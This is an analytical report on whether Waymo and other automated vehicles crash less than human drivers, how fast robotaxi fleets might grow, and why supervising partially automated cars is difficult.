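The other adjustment gives more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo's cars drive most, and it can greatly change the estimated crash rate for human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27 for the whole urban area, including Oakland. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining difference probably comes from comparing dense city streets with a much wider region.

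This may be why the two analyses disagree about San Francisco. In Waymo's analysis, the city has the largest reduction in injury crashes, 90 percent. Teoh and colleagues, who counted all police-reportable crashes, found a reduction of 35 percent there, the smallest of the three main cities, compared with 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable may also contribute. Waymo's approach is reasonable, since a comparison should use the streets its cars drive on, but the 90 percent figure depends heavily on a model of where crashes happen. Even against the lower benchmark of 1.27, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 47 percent lower.

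### Criticisms of the comparison

Critics often say the average driver is too easy to beat. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human crash figures include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That is a good reason to use the average, but it also means the data can't show how Waymo's cars compare with a careful driver.

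*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects several other objections. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, says outsiders lack the raw data for an unbiased analysis. Waymo answers that anyone can download its crash lists and mileage. The IIHS study supports Waymo here, because it assessed each crash independently and still found a large reduction, although its mileage data came from the company.

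Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, notes that robotaxis often drive empty. He estimates that a robotaxi has nobody inside for half its miles and one person for the other half, while an ordinary taxi has only its driver for half its miles and a passenger too for the other half. On average, the robotaxi therefore carries a third as many people who could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tested how much this matters. Among fairly serious crashes, somebody was injured in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human-driven vehicles. When the driverless car had a passenger, its figure rose to 44 percent. Empty seats therefore account for about 42 percent of the gap in injury rates.

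Waymo's best reply is that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes did, and airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied. Empty seats can't explain the pedestrian figures either.

Koopman also objects to pooling years of results from software that keeps changing, and thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. The pooled record is at least fairly recent, since Waymo's cars drove more than a third of the 271 million miles in the first half of 2026. But a new fault like the one in the August 2025 release would barely change an average over so many miles.

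Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim means little without details of the help humans give the cars. Waymo points to an audit in which the German company TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice. Either way, the crash rates are valid as results for the cars and their remote staff together, but they don't measure how well the cars would do alone.

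### Other companies

Waymo's results don't show how other companies' driverless cars perform. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't tell how often their cars crash. A company with ten reported crashes might have driven one million miles or fifty million.

The clearest warning is Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis in San Francisco until October 2023. Chen and Shladover (2024) found in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in the city than Waymo's. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise car. The car then dragged the victim about 20 feet as it pulled over to the curb. Pulling over is normally the cautious choice, but a human driver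 would probably have stopped at once.

Jang avoids the need for the missing mileage by comparing the types of crashes driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than the number. A crash in which one vehicle turns across another's path is a typical failure of negotiation. Such crashes made up a share of driverless cars' crashes that was less than half the share for human drivers. A language model sorted the crash reports, and the result is less certain under some ways of matching the two groups. Waymo accounted for 79 percent of the driverless cases, so the finding is weak evidence about other companies' cars.

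### Are 270 million miles enough to compare deaths?

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet may not have had any. If it has driven *n* miles without one, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that its true rate is below 3 ÷ *n* fatal crashes per mile. The rule works because the chance of seeing no crashes when *m* are expected is e^(−*m*), which falls to 5 percent when *m* is about 3.

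The US had 1.19 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024, according to NHTSA figures quoted in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. A fleet would need to drive about 252 million miles without a death to show that it does better (3 ÷ 1.19 × 100 million), so 271 million would be just enough.

Waymo does not meet the rule's condition of no fatal crashes. Its cars had been in two by the time they had driven 127 million miles, although Zipper notes that the company was not directly responsible for either. With two crashes, the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.3.

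The national death rate is also a poor benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers on ordinary streets in Waymo's cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. To show a rate below that, Waymo would need about 286 million miles with no third fatal crash, and it has driven 271 million.

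Critics have read too much into the same two crashes. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by two, which gives about 64 million miles per fatal crash. He concluded that Waymo had a higher death rate than American drivers, who go about 80 million miles per death. This repeats the mistake of comparing vehicles in fatal crashes with deaths. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were in a fatal crash about every 45 million miles, so Waymo's record looks better when the units match. But two crashes are too few to show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 500 million.

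If Waymo's cars have half as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers, the company would need to drive roughly 900 million miles to have a four-in-five chance of showing a difference. At its early 2026 pace, reaching that total would take about three more years. Koopman's estimate is 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it has not yet driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

### What caution costs, and what rear-end crashes show

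Engineers can make a driverless car more cautious by having its software reject more gaps in traffic. Suppose a car meets 10,000 gaps and the software rejects 200 as too risky. If only one of those would have led to a crash, the car has avoided one crash and waited unnecessarily 199 times. A bolder setting would prevent most of the unnecessary waits but might cause the crash.

Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars failed at many of the challenges human drivers face. This argument holds when a child runs out from behind a parked car, because a mistake there would often cause a crash. It is less convincing at a merge or a four-way stop, where a car that can't decide what to do can stay put.

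Staying put could also cause crashes, if drivers run into the back of the car. Every rear-end crash between two vehicles has one that hits and one that is hit, so human drivers as a group are in each role equally often. Jang found that driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind only about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Either they seldom run into others, or they brake so unexpectedly that others often run into them.

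Rates per mile help separate these explanations. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did (two crashes, where human drivers would typically have had about 22). Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often than they hit one another (13 crashes instead of about 22). Chance could just about explain the second difference, but there is no sign that Waymo's hesitation gets its cars hit more often than other cars.

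An automated car may still cause some of the crashes in which it is hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues looked at 53 front-to-rear crashes across all companies, including some with supervised test cars. The automated car hit the vehicle ahead in only 3, but they judged it the main cause, or possibly the main cause, in 7. So in at least four crashes, the automated car may have been to blame for being hit, which can happen when a car stops unnecessarily.

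Driverless cars also get hit while standing still in situations where human drivers are usually moving. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, Jang found that the driverless car was stationary in 65 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for human-driven vehicles. Some of these cars were probably yielding sensibly, and others may have been stuck.

Waymo's comparison also misses crashes that its cars may help cause without making contact. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, the crash does not count in Waymo's rate. Waymo leaves such cases out because police data also omit vehicles that made no contact, so the same rule applies to robotaxis and human drivers. But the omission favors robotaxis if they stop in the road more often than people do.

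### How a safe fleet can fail thousands of times a week

Suppose, for illustration, that a car handles 99.9 percent of negotiated encounters correctly and meets 20 of them on each trip. Its chance of completing a trip without a failure is 0.999 to the 20th power, or about 98 percent. About 2 percent of trips would then include a failure, or about 10,000 trips a week for a fleet that gives 500,000 rides a week.

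If the same fleet drove about 4 million miles a week at Waymo's actual crash rate, it would be in about three injury crashes a week. Its crash record would look excellent even though thousands of people had waited behind its cars or had to guess what the cars were doing. To fail on only one trip in 1,000, the cars would have to handle 99.995 percent of encounters correctly.

Most of these failures might last only a few seconds. Human drivers also fumble at four-way stops. Nobody has measured how often, but if they do so once in every 1,000 encounters, this imaginary fleet is as reliable as they are.

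### What "unreliable" can fairly mean

Studies using police reports, insurance claims and independent readings of crash reports all show that Waymo's cars are no more likely than an average driver to hurt someone on the city streets where they have driven most. They can still fairly be called unreliable in the narrower sense that they sometimes break a rule, block a road or need help where most people would manage alone. Liu told Zipper that about 95 percent of the situations in which automated cars crash or hand back control would be routine for a human, though that is only one expert's estimate.

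The good crash record applies only to certain roads and conditions. Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways, includes hardly any driving in snow and covers five of the company's fifteen service areas. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or to other companies.

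When Waymo withdraws its cars from roads that give them trouble, as it did from freeways in November, there is no record of how they would have done there. An 82 percent reduction on city streets is therefore a poor guide to how they would do on a rural highway, where the hazards are different and stopping is less likely to be safe. A car that stops because it is unsure usually delays the driver behind by a few seconds on a 25-mile-an-hour street, but at 65 miles an hour that driver may not be able to stop in time.

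## How much driving people will still do, and for how long

Many argue that people will still do most driving for years. They start from the fact that Waymo's crash record comes from city streets the company chose. They add that companies offer driverless rides only in areas they pick, owners replace their cars slowly, many places cost too much to serve, and lawmakers and the public take time to agree.

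If "most" means more than half of miles driven, the answer depends on how fast driverless fleets grow. Some of the premises limit that growth much more than others, and several have little to do with whether a car can handle a four-way stop.

### What 20,000 robotaxis would add up to

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, up from about 4,000 in October 2026. If each car drives 60,000 miles a year, the fleet will cover 1.2 billion miles a year. Americans drove 3,323.8 billion miles in 2025, according to *Traffic Volume Trends* (Federal Highway Administration, 2026). Waymo's share of that total would be about one mile in 2,800.

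Human driving is still growing. The Federal Highway Administration estimates that Americans drove 12.9 billion more miles in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. That increase is more than ten times what 20,000 robotaxis would drive in a year.

The assumed 60,000 miles a year per car is a little high. Waymo's cars drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, which is roughly 50,000 miles a year each, and they drove many of those miles without passengers.

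Still, a tiny share can grow quickly. The table starts from 20,000 cars at the end of 2027 and keeps total US driving constant.

| Growth of the fleet | Reaches 10% of US miles | Reaches 50% of US miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | Late 2041 | Late 2045 |
| One doubling a year | Early 2036 | Mid-2038 |
| One doubling every six months | Early 2032 | Early 2033 |

If robotaxi driving doubled every year, robotaxis would drive about 1 percent of miles at the end of 2032 and 10 percent only about three years later. At 1 percent, many people would probably conclude that little had changed.

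The later doublings are much harder than the early ones, because each requires twice as many additional cars as the one before. A 10 percent share takes about 5.5 million robotaxis, and a 50 percent share takes about 28 million. Mobility Global's *U.S. Vehicle Sales Unlikely to Regain Pre-Pandemic Levels This Decade* (2026) forecasts that Americans will buy 16.1 million new light vehicles in 2026. Going from 2.8 million robotaxis to 5.5 million in a year would use about a sixth of those sales, which is conceivable, but going from 14 million to 28 million would use nearly 90 percent. The dates in the right-hand column are therefore probably too early, especially in the bottom row.

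Waymo's recent growth is mixed evidence about which row to believe. Its weekly rides rose tenfold in less than two years, doubling every six or seven months. Its fleet has grown far more slowly. Its recalls covered 3,067 cars in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, an increase of 46 percent in eleven months. Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026) gives an intermediate target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. Waymo will almost certainly miss that target unless thousands of finished cars are waiting to enter service.

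Waymo is unlikely to lack the money to expand its fleet. Reuters reports that it has borrowed $5 billion and raised $16 billion from investors. Even at an assumed $150,000 each, 16,000 more cars would cost only $2.4 billion. But *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) points out that the company also needs people to help the cars. At Waymo's February ratio of one remote assistant on duty for about every 43 cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants at any moment, and 5.5 million cars would need nearly 130,000.

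### Owners keep their cars for a long time

The average vehicle on American roads is now a record 13 years old, according to a Toyota executive quoted in *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity* (Kirchner, 2026). Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years* gives a nearly identical figure from a trade association. The average was 10.4 years in 2008, according to *“새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026), in the Korean newspaper Herald Economy. Cars last longer than they used to, and new ones are expensive. *The average cost for a new vehicle in the U.S.* (Rubin, 2026) reports that buyers now pay an average of more than $51,000, and that some are taking out longer loans to afford it.

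S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) counts 289 million light vehicles in use and estimates that owners scrap 4.5 percent of them a year. At that rate, it takes about 22 years to scrap as many vehicles as are now on the road. If every new vehicle sold from tomorrow could drive itself anywhere, they would make up half of the vehicles in use after nine years. They would account for half of the miles driven somewhat sooner, because people drive newer cars more.

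More realistically, suppose 5 percent of new vehicles sold in 2028 can drive themselves, and that share rises by five percentage points every year. By the end of 2037, half of new vehicles can drive themselves, but only about 15 percent of all vehicles on the road can.

This argument is strong for privately owned cars but weak for robotaxis, because people can ride in a robotaxi without replacing the car they own. The average American vehicle covers about 11,500 miles a year, so a robotaxi that covers 60,000 drives as many miles as about five average vehicles. Robotaxis could therefore drive 10 percent of all miles while making up less than 2 percent of all vehicles.

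Drivers in some countries also replace their cars sooner than Americans do. The average car in China is less than seven years old, according to Carscoops' *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* (2026), so a new feature that Chinese buyers want should spread through traffic there sooner than in America.

### Private cars that need no supervision

Software could get around slow turnover by letting cars people already own drive themselves. Tesla has promised this since 2016. It now expects to allow unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). But Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described this as owners adding their cars to a robotaxi fleet that Tesla manages. The cars would drive unsupervised only where that fleet already operates, mostly small parts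 of six metropolitan areas. An owner in one of these areas might earn money from her car while she is at work, but it couldn't drive her to another state unsupervised.

Tesla has not explained what owners will earn under this limited plan or who will insure the cars (Mehrotra, 2026, *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*). On the same earnings call, the company skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrades for cars with an older computer (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Tesla hopes to deliver some of its purpose-built Cybercabs to customers, but Elon Musk expects almost all of them to stay in the company's own fleet (Mehrotra, 2026, *Tesla wants you to ride its Cybercab, not own one*).

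Other carmakers are starting with highways. The 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, a large luxury SUV, will be the first General Motors model to let drivers take their eyes off the road. Cheaper models will follow, but Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, found no date for them. Mercedes-Benz is bringing hands-free driving at up to 85 miles an hour to approved American highways in spring 2027. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, describes it as a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so a person must still supervise.

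Even if Tesla's software worked everywhere, it would not end human driving. Suppose there are three million Teslas in the United States and an update lets all of them drive themselves on every trip. At 11,500 miles a year each, they would cover about 1 percent of American miles. That is nearly thirty times the share Waymo's planned fleet would cover, and the change could happen in a week.

### Where people drive, and what a ride costs

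Waymo's territory is growing fast. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes an expansion that took about a week and added roughly a sixth to the area Bloomberg had estimated. Rivals are expanding too. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that a fully driverless service had just started on the Las Vegas Strip at the start of December. Companies serve only chosen areas today, but we can infer little from that about how large those areas will be in ten years.

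Federal figures for 2025 give a better idea of what companies would have to cover.

| Type of road | Billion miles driven | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Urban roads other than Interstates | 1,700 | 51% |
| Urban Interstates | 588 | 18% |
| Rural Interstates | 274 | 8% |
| Other rural roads | 762 | 23% |

Rural roads carry 31 percent of the miles driven, so if robotaxis did all the urban driving and none of the rural driving, people would do less than a third of the total. The cost of serving the countryside therefore can't by itself keep people doing most of the driving. But "urban" here includes suburbs and towns with as few as 5,000 people, and many of those may be nearly as hard to serve profitably as the countryside. Interstates matter almost as much as rural roads. While Waymo stays off freeways, as it has since California's ban in November, it can't do at least a quarter of American driving.

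A robotaxi costs money even while it waits. Early in 2026, each Waymo car gave about 24 rides a day. If the car, its depot, cleaning and remote staff cost $150 a day before it drives a mile, each ride has to cover $6.25 of that. In a small town where the car gives six rides a day, each ride has to cover $25, and the car probably has to drive further to pick people up.

A household could avoid this problem by owning a driverless car, because the car would not depend on other people nearby wanting rides. High rural costs are therefore more of an obstacle to driverless taxis than to driverless cars in general. But nobody sells a driverless car that works on rural roads, and such cars would enter the fleet as slowly as other new cars do.

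Robotaxis are expensive even in dense cities. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, found that an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 in spring 2025, compared with $15.58 on Uber and $14.44 on Lyft. Judging by Waymo's mileage and ride totals, passengers travel about 4 miles per ride, so the price is about $5 a mile. The motoring association AAA put the full cost of owning and driving a new car in 2025 at 77 cents a mile. Car owners save only fuel and some wear by leaving the car at home, so a robotaxi has to cost even less than 77 cents a mile to tempt them.

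These figures are prices, not costs, which Waymo does not publish. Prices could fall a lot as cars get cheaper and companies compete. ARK Invest, an investment firm that holds Tesla shares, has forecast that robotaxi rides could eventually cost 25 cents a mile. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, though, the company would have to run it for about 12 cents per mile driven, including repairs and electricity, just to break even. Robotaxis mainly compete with taxis at $5 a mile but would compete with owning a car at 50 cents.

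### Law and public consent

The law delays driverless service much more in some places than in others.

| Place | What the rules allow | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | States decide who may run driverless cars on their roads, while NHTSA regulates how companies build them | Rules differ by state; California requires permits from two agencies |
| United Kingdom | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national system, with permits for pilot services from spring 2026 | The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027 |
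| European Union | A 2022 regulation lets carmakers seek approval for fully automated vehicles | It began with a cap of 1,500 cars of each type a year; each country decides where they may drive |
| China | Cities such as Shenzhen, Wuhan and Beijing license services under their own rules | At the start of 2026 there was no single national law, and permits covered particular districts |

In most American states where Waymo operates, the law doesn't keep its fleet small. If every state legalized driverless service tomorrow, Waymo would still have about 4,500 cars. A company's own choices can matter as much as the rules. Lambert writes that Tesla has a safety driver in every Bay Area robotaxi because it doesn't want to give California the data required for a driverless permit.

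In other places the law is the main obstacle. In February 2026 New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis outside New York City after it failed to win enough support in the legislature. Europeans have also had to wait for rules that weren't needed in Phoenix.

Public opinion can change faster than the law. In AAA's 2025 survey, only 13 percent of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and about six in ten were afraid to. But few of them had tried one, and nearly 150,000 people in Dallas rode with Waymo before its service there opened to everyone. People who never ride in robotaxis still share the road with them and can complain to the officials who grant permits.

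### If cars could negotiate tomorrow

Even if an update tonight gave every driverless car a skilled human's feel for merges, four-way stops and hand signals, people would do nearly as much driving for at least the next few years as they would otherwise. Waymo would have the same number of cars, owners would still have 13-year-old vehicles, small towns would still have too few passengers, and Britain's new system would not start any sooner.

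The benefits would come later, through faster growth. Cars that rarely needed help would need fewer remote staff. Shorter waits would let each car give more rides a day, and officials would receive fewer complaints about blocked streets. If these changes raised growth from 50 percent a year to 100 percent, robotaxis would reach 10 percent of miles almost six years earlier.

Private cars would gain the most if driverless systems could negotiate with other road users. A robotaxi company can avoid difficult streets, but someone who buys a car expects it to take her wherever she needs to go. If it can handle most intersections but not all, she still has to be able to drive. Negotiation is therefore a bigger obstacle to replacing private drivers than to running a taxi service. Even after companies solve it, people will be slow to replace the cars they already own.

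### Forecasts and their record

In 2025 Goldman Sachs, a bank that earns fees from companies raising money, forecast that American ride-hailing would have about 35,000 robotaxis by 2030. If Waymo meets its target, it will have more than half that many by 2027. Also in 2025, the World Economic Forum and Boston Consulting Group forecast that 4 percent of new private cars sold in 2035 would have Level 4 automation. The Forum is funded largely by big companies, and the consultancy advises carmakers, who benefit from hearing that they have time to adapt but should start spending now.

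Companies that build driverless cars have a strong reason to promise early dates, and their record is poor. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that most Lyft rides would be in autonomous cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In July 2025 he said Tesla's robotaxi service would probably reach half of the US population by the end of that year, but it fell far short.

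Waymo made a similar promise in 2018, when it announced a deal with Jaguar for up to 20,000 electric cars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. Eight years later, its whole fleet is less than a quarter of that size. The new plan deserves more trust because Waymo now has a working business and the money to buy cars, but Waymo could still fall short of it.

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly erred in the other direction. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and found that almost everyone had expected too little, except company leaders, who had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies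 had reached $100 billion by July.

Driving software may improve much faster than its history suggests, so Musk's missed dates are a poor reason to dismiss driverless cars. Todd's findings are a good reason to expect the software to improve sooner than most people think, because they cover AI revenue, which measures what customers pay for, as well as test scores. They are a weaker reason to expect millions of robotaxis soon afterwards. An AI company can serve a million new customers from data centers, but a robotaxi company needs a car for every few dozen daily rides, somewhere to charge and clean it, and permission to use the road.

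Waymo's fleet size at the end of 2027 will be an early test of forecasts that driverless cars won't reach a 10 percent share until the 2040s. If the fleet grows as it did over the past year, it will have about 7,000 cars. If it has 20,000, those forecasts will be much harder to defend.

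## Who is responsible in a partly automated car

Many people already share the driving with software. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites an estimate that 54 percent of 2023-model vehicles from the main carmakers in the US market, excluding Tesla, can keep themselves centered in a lane. When one of these cars misjudges a merge, "Who was responsible?" can mean who was driving, who could have intervened, or who is legally accountable. In an ordinary car, the answer to all three questions is the driver.

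| Car | Does the driving | Can step in | Answers in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Level 2 | Mostly software | Driver, if she notices in time | Usually the driver, sometimes the manufacturer too |
| Level 3 | Software, until the takeover | Driver, some seconds after an alert | Depends on the country and on what the driver did |
| Robotaxi | Software | Remote staff, usually once the car has stopped | A company, not the passenger |

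A Level 2 driver may therefore be held responsible for a decision that the software made and that she had a second to correct. Whether this is fair depends partly on how often the software needs correcting and how well people can correct it.

### A hundred days in Queensland

Zuduo Zheng, a professor of civil engineering at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues used a Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) daily on Queensland roads for more than 100 days. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) reports more than 500 safety-critical events, in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation in how it interpreted the road. Every trip required at least one intervention.

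At one zipper merge, neither the Tesla nor the other vehicle slowed, and Zheng had to intervene quickly. The system often struggled at complex roundabouts and on steep or poorly marked streets crowded with parked cars. It mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians. The team had to intervene more than 90 percent of the time in school zones and other areas with time-restricted speed limits. When a car ahead stopped near a railway crossing, Zheng braked hard because the Tesla might otherwise have ended up on the tracks. Most of the failures happened in everyday situations, but Zheng also found that the car often drove with a precision few people could match.

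One team testing one car can show that a fault exists and recurs. The Tesla weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge, which is better evidence than a single video clip. If the team made at least one trip a day, we can estimate from the rule of three that fewer than 3 percent of trips with this car, on these roads and with these drivers, would have gone without an intervention.

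The trial can't show how the system compares with a human driver, because nobody drove the same routes without it and Zheng's article gives no total distance. Cautious testers also intervene sooner than relaxed ones. The Queensland transport department sponsors Zheng's position, and he uses the findings to argue for clearer markings and signs. The software also changes quickly, and zecar reports that Tesla has begun rolling out a new version in Australia.

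Tesla reports far better results in *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for European approval. It describes more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, each covering one encounter with something like a traffic light or a crosswalk. The system passed 98.9 percent of 6,974 roundabout tests and 99.2 percent of intersection tests, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events. But a trip contains many encounters, so even at 99.2 percent, a drive through 20 intersections has about a 15 percent chance of including a failure. That is still much better than the Queensland result, perhaps because Tesla chose the routes or because its testers counted fewer things as failures.

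Nine former Tesla employees who labeled driving videos told Reuters (2026) that the system still had trouble with basic tasks such as avoiding emergency vehicles and stopping for school buses. Reuters did not see the videos. Screens in the employees' office displayed the average distance between interventions, which one of the nine said went "up and down like the stock market." NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas in October 2025 after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights, according to Carrier Management (2025). Because these reports come from a very large fleet, they show a pattern of faults but not how often the faults occur.

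### Why supervising is harder than it looks

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they think people do it badly, then leave people the parts that the designers could not automate, including watching the machine. Earlier experiments had found that even motivated people can't keep an effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Skills also fade without use, yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job takes more skill than usual.

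Better software can make this worse. In 2024 the research firm AMCI drove a Tesla with the supervised system for just over 1,000 miles and intervened more than 75 times, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving 'Occasionally Dangerously Inept' In 1,000-Mile Independent Test*. That is about once every 13 miles. Suppose one in 100 of those interventions prevented a crash. Without supervision, the car would then crash about every 1,300 miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study of Waymo had a police-reportable crash about every 250,000 miles. To match them, the person supervising could fail to prevent only about one in 190 of the Tesla's crashes.

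If the software became ten times better, the driver would need to catch only 18 of every 19 dangerous moments. But those moments would come only every 13,000 miles, or about once a year for an average American car, and by then she would have had months of evidence that she didn't need to intervene.

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 followed lapses in supervision by drivers of Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In San Antonio, the driver kept glancing at the car's infotainment screen. A car ahead swerved out of the lane to avoid a stationary Honda, and the Ford hit it at about 75 miles an hour, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, an impaired driver who was probably using her phone was going 72 miles an hour in a 45 zone when she hit two stopped cars, killing two people. The recorders showed no braking or steering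 by the driver or the system before either impact.

Ford's cars had a camera to check that drivers were watching the road. The NTSB found that a brief glance ahead could reset the timer for the distraction alert. The camera also could not detect whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held up in front of it.

Better monitoring would help, but drivers can keep their eyes on the road and still fail to act. In an experiment that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 people supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then did not respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its lane. Twenty-one people (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it, although the researchers had explained the system's limits. Many of them had expected the car to avoid it.

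In a month-long study that IIHS published in 2024, 14 people new to Tesla's older Autopilot system drove more than 12,000 miles with it and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every 3 miles. They usually responded within about 3 seconds, often by nudging the wheel. A nudge stops the warning, but the driver may still not know what is happening around her.

There is less evidence about how lack of practice affects drivers. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and deciding what to do next. If the same is true of driving, people who rely on automation will still be able to steer, but may get worse at judging what other drivers intend.

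### Too little time to take over at a merge

A takeover takes longer than most negotiations do. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to take back control. Drivers who felt no urgency were much slower. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people who took over at their own pace needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Even after drivers take back control, their steering can be unsteady. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that it took 35 to 40 seconds to settle.

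Most such experiments begin with an alert, but a Level 2 car that misjudges another driver often gives none, because its software has not detected the mistake.

Suppose a supervised car and another vehicle are side by side at 30 miles an hour, two seconds from the point where their lanes merge. A person driving for herself would already have eased off slightly to see whether the other driver was making room. A person supervising has to predict what her own car will do as well as what the other driver will do. If her car is about to brake, her intervention may be unnecessary and could confuse the other driver. If she waits a second to find out, she travels another 44 feet and uses half the time she has left.

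The other driver has meanwhile been responding to how the software moves the car. If the car has slowed and its supervisor then accelerates, she withdraws an offer to yield that she never meant to make. A four-way stop is safer because the cars are barely moving, but she finds it as hard there as the drivers around her do to tell whether her car is yielding or frozen.

The best time to take over is therefore before the negotiation starts. Cars can make this easier by letting drivers adjust the steering slightly without switching the system off. Drivers of such cars stay more engaged, according to an IIHS study described in Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*.

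### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

Some driver-assistance features clearly prevent crashes. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a collision is near, so the driver still has to drive. A study by UMTRI (2026), a transportation institute at the University of Michigan, and General Motors found that this feature led to a 57 percent reduction in injury crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA, used equipment data on 98 million vehicles and found a 49 percent reduction when crashes of this type were counted at all severities.

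Features that drive continuously have a weaker record. The PARTS study compared cars that only nudge the driver back into the lane with cars that also keep themselves centered.

| Equipment | Reduction in crashes where one car leaves the road | Reduction in those with moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping assistance | 5.3% | 9.2% |
| Lane-keeping assistance and lane centering | 4.4% | 10.6% |

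Lane centering made no clear difference. But the PARTS data recorded only which features each car had, not whether they were on. If lane centering halved these crashes whenever it was on, but drivers used it for only a tenth of the driving in which such crashes occur, the total would fall by 5 percent.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked for a hidden benefit of this kind. She found that Nissan Rogues with partial automation hit the vehicle ahead 62 percent less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while Rogues with only warnings and emergency braking did so 49 percent less often (IIHS, 2024). However, the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use it. The better-equipped Rogues were also more likely to have good headlights, and the differences were greatest in the dark. In BMWs, partial automation had no significant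 effect on crashes in which a car left its lane. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) covered cars from model years 2013 to 2019, so newer systems may do better.

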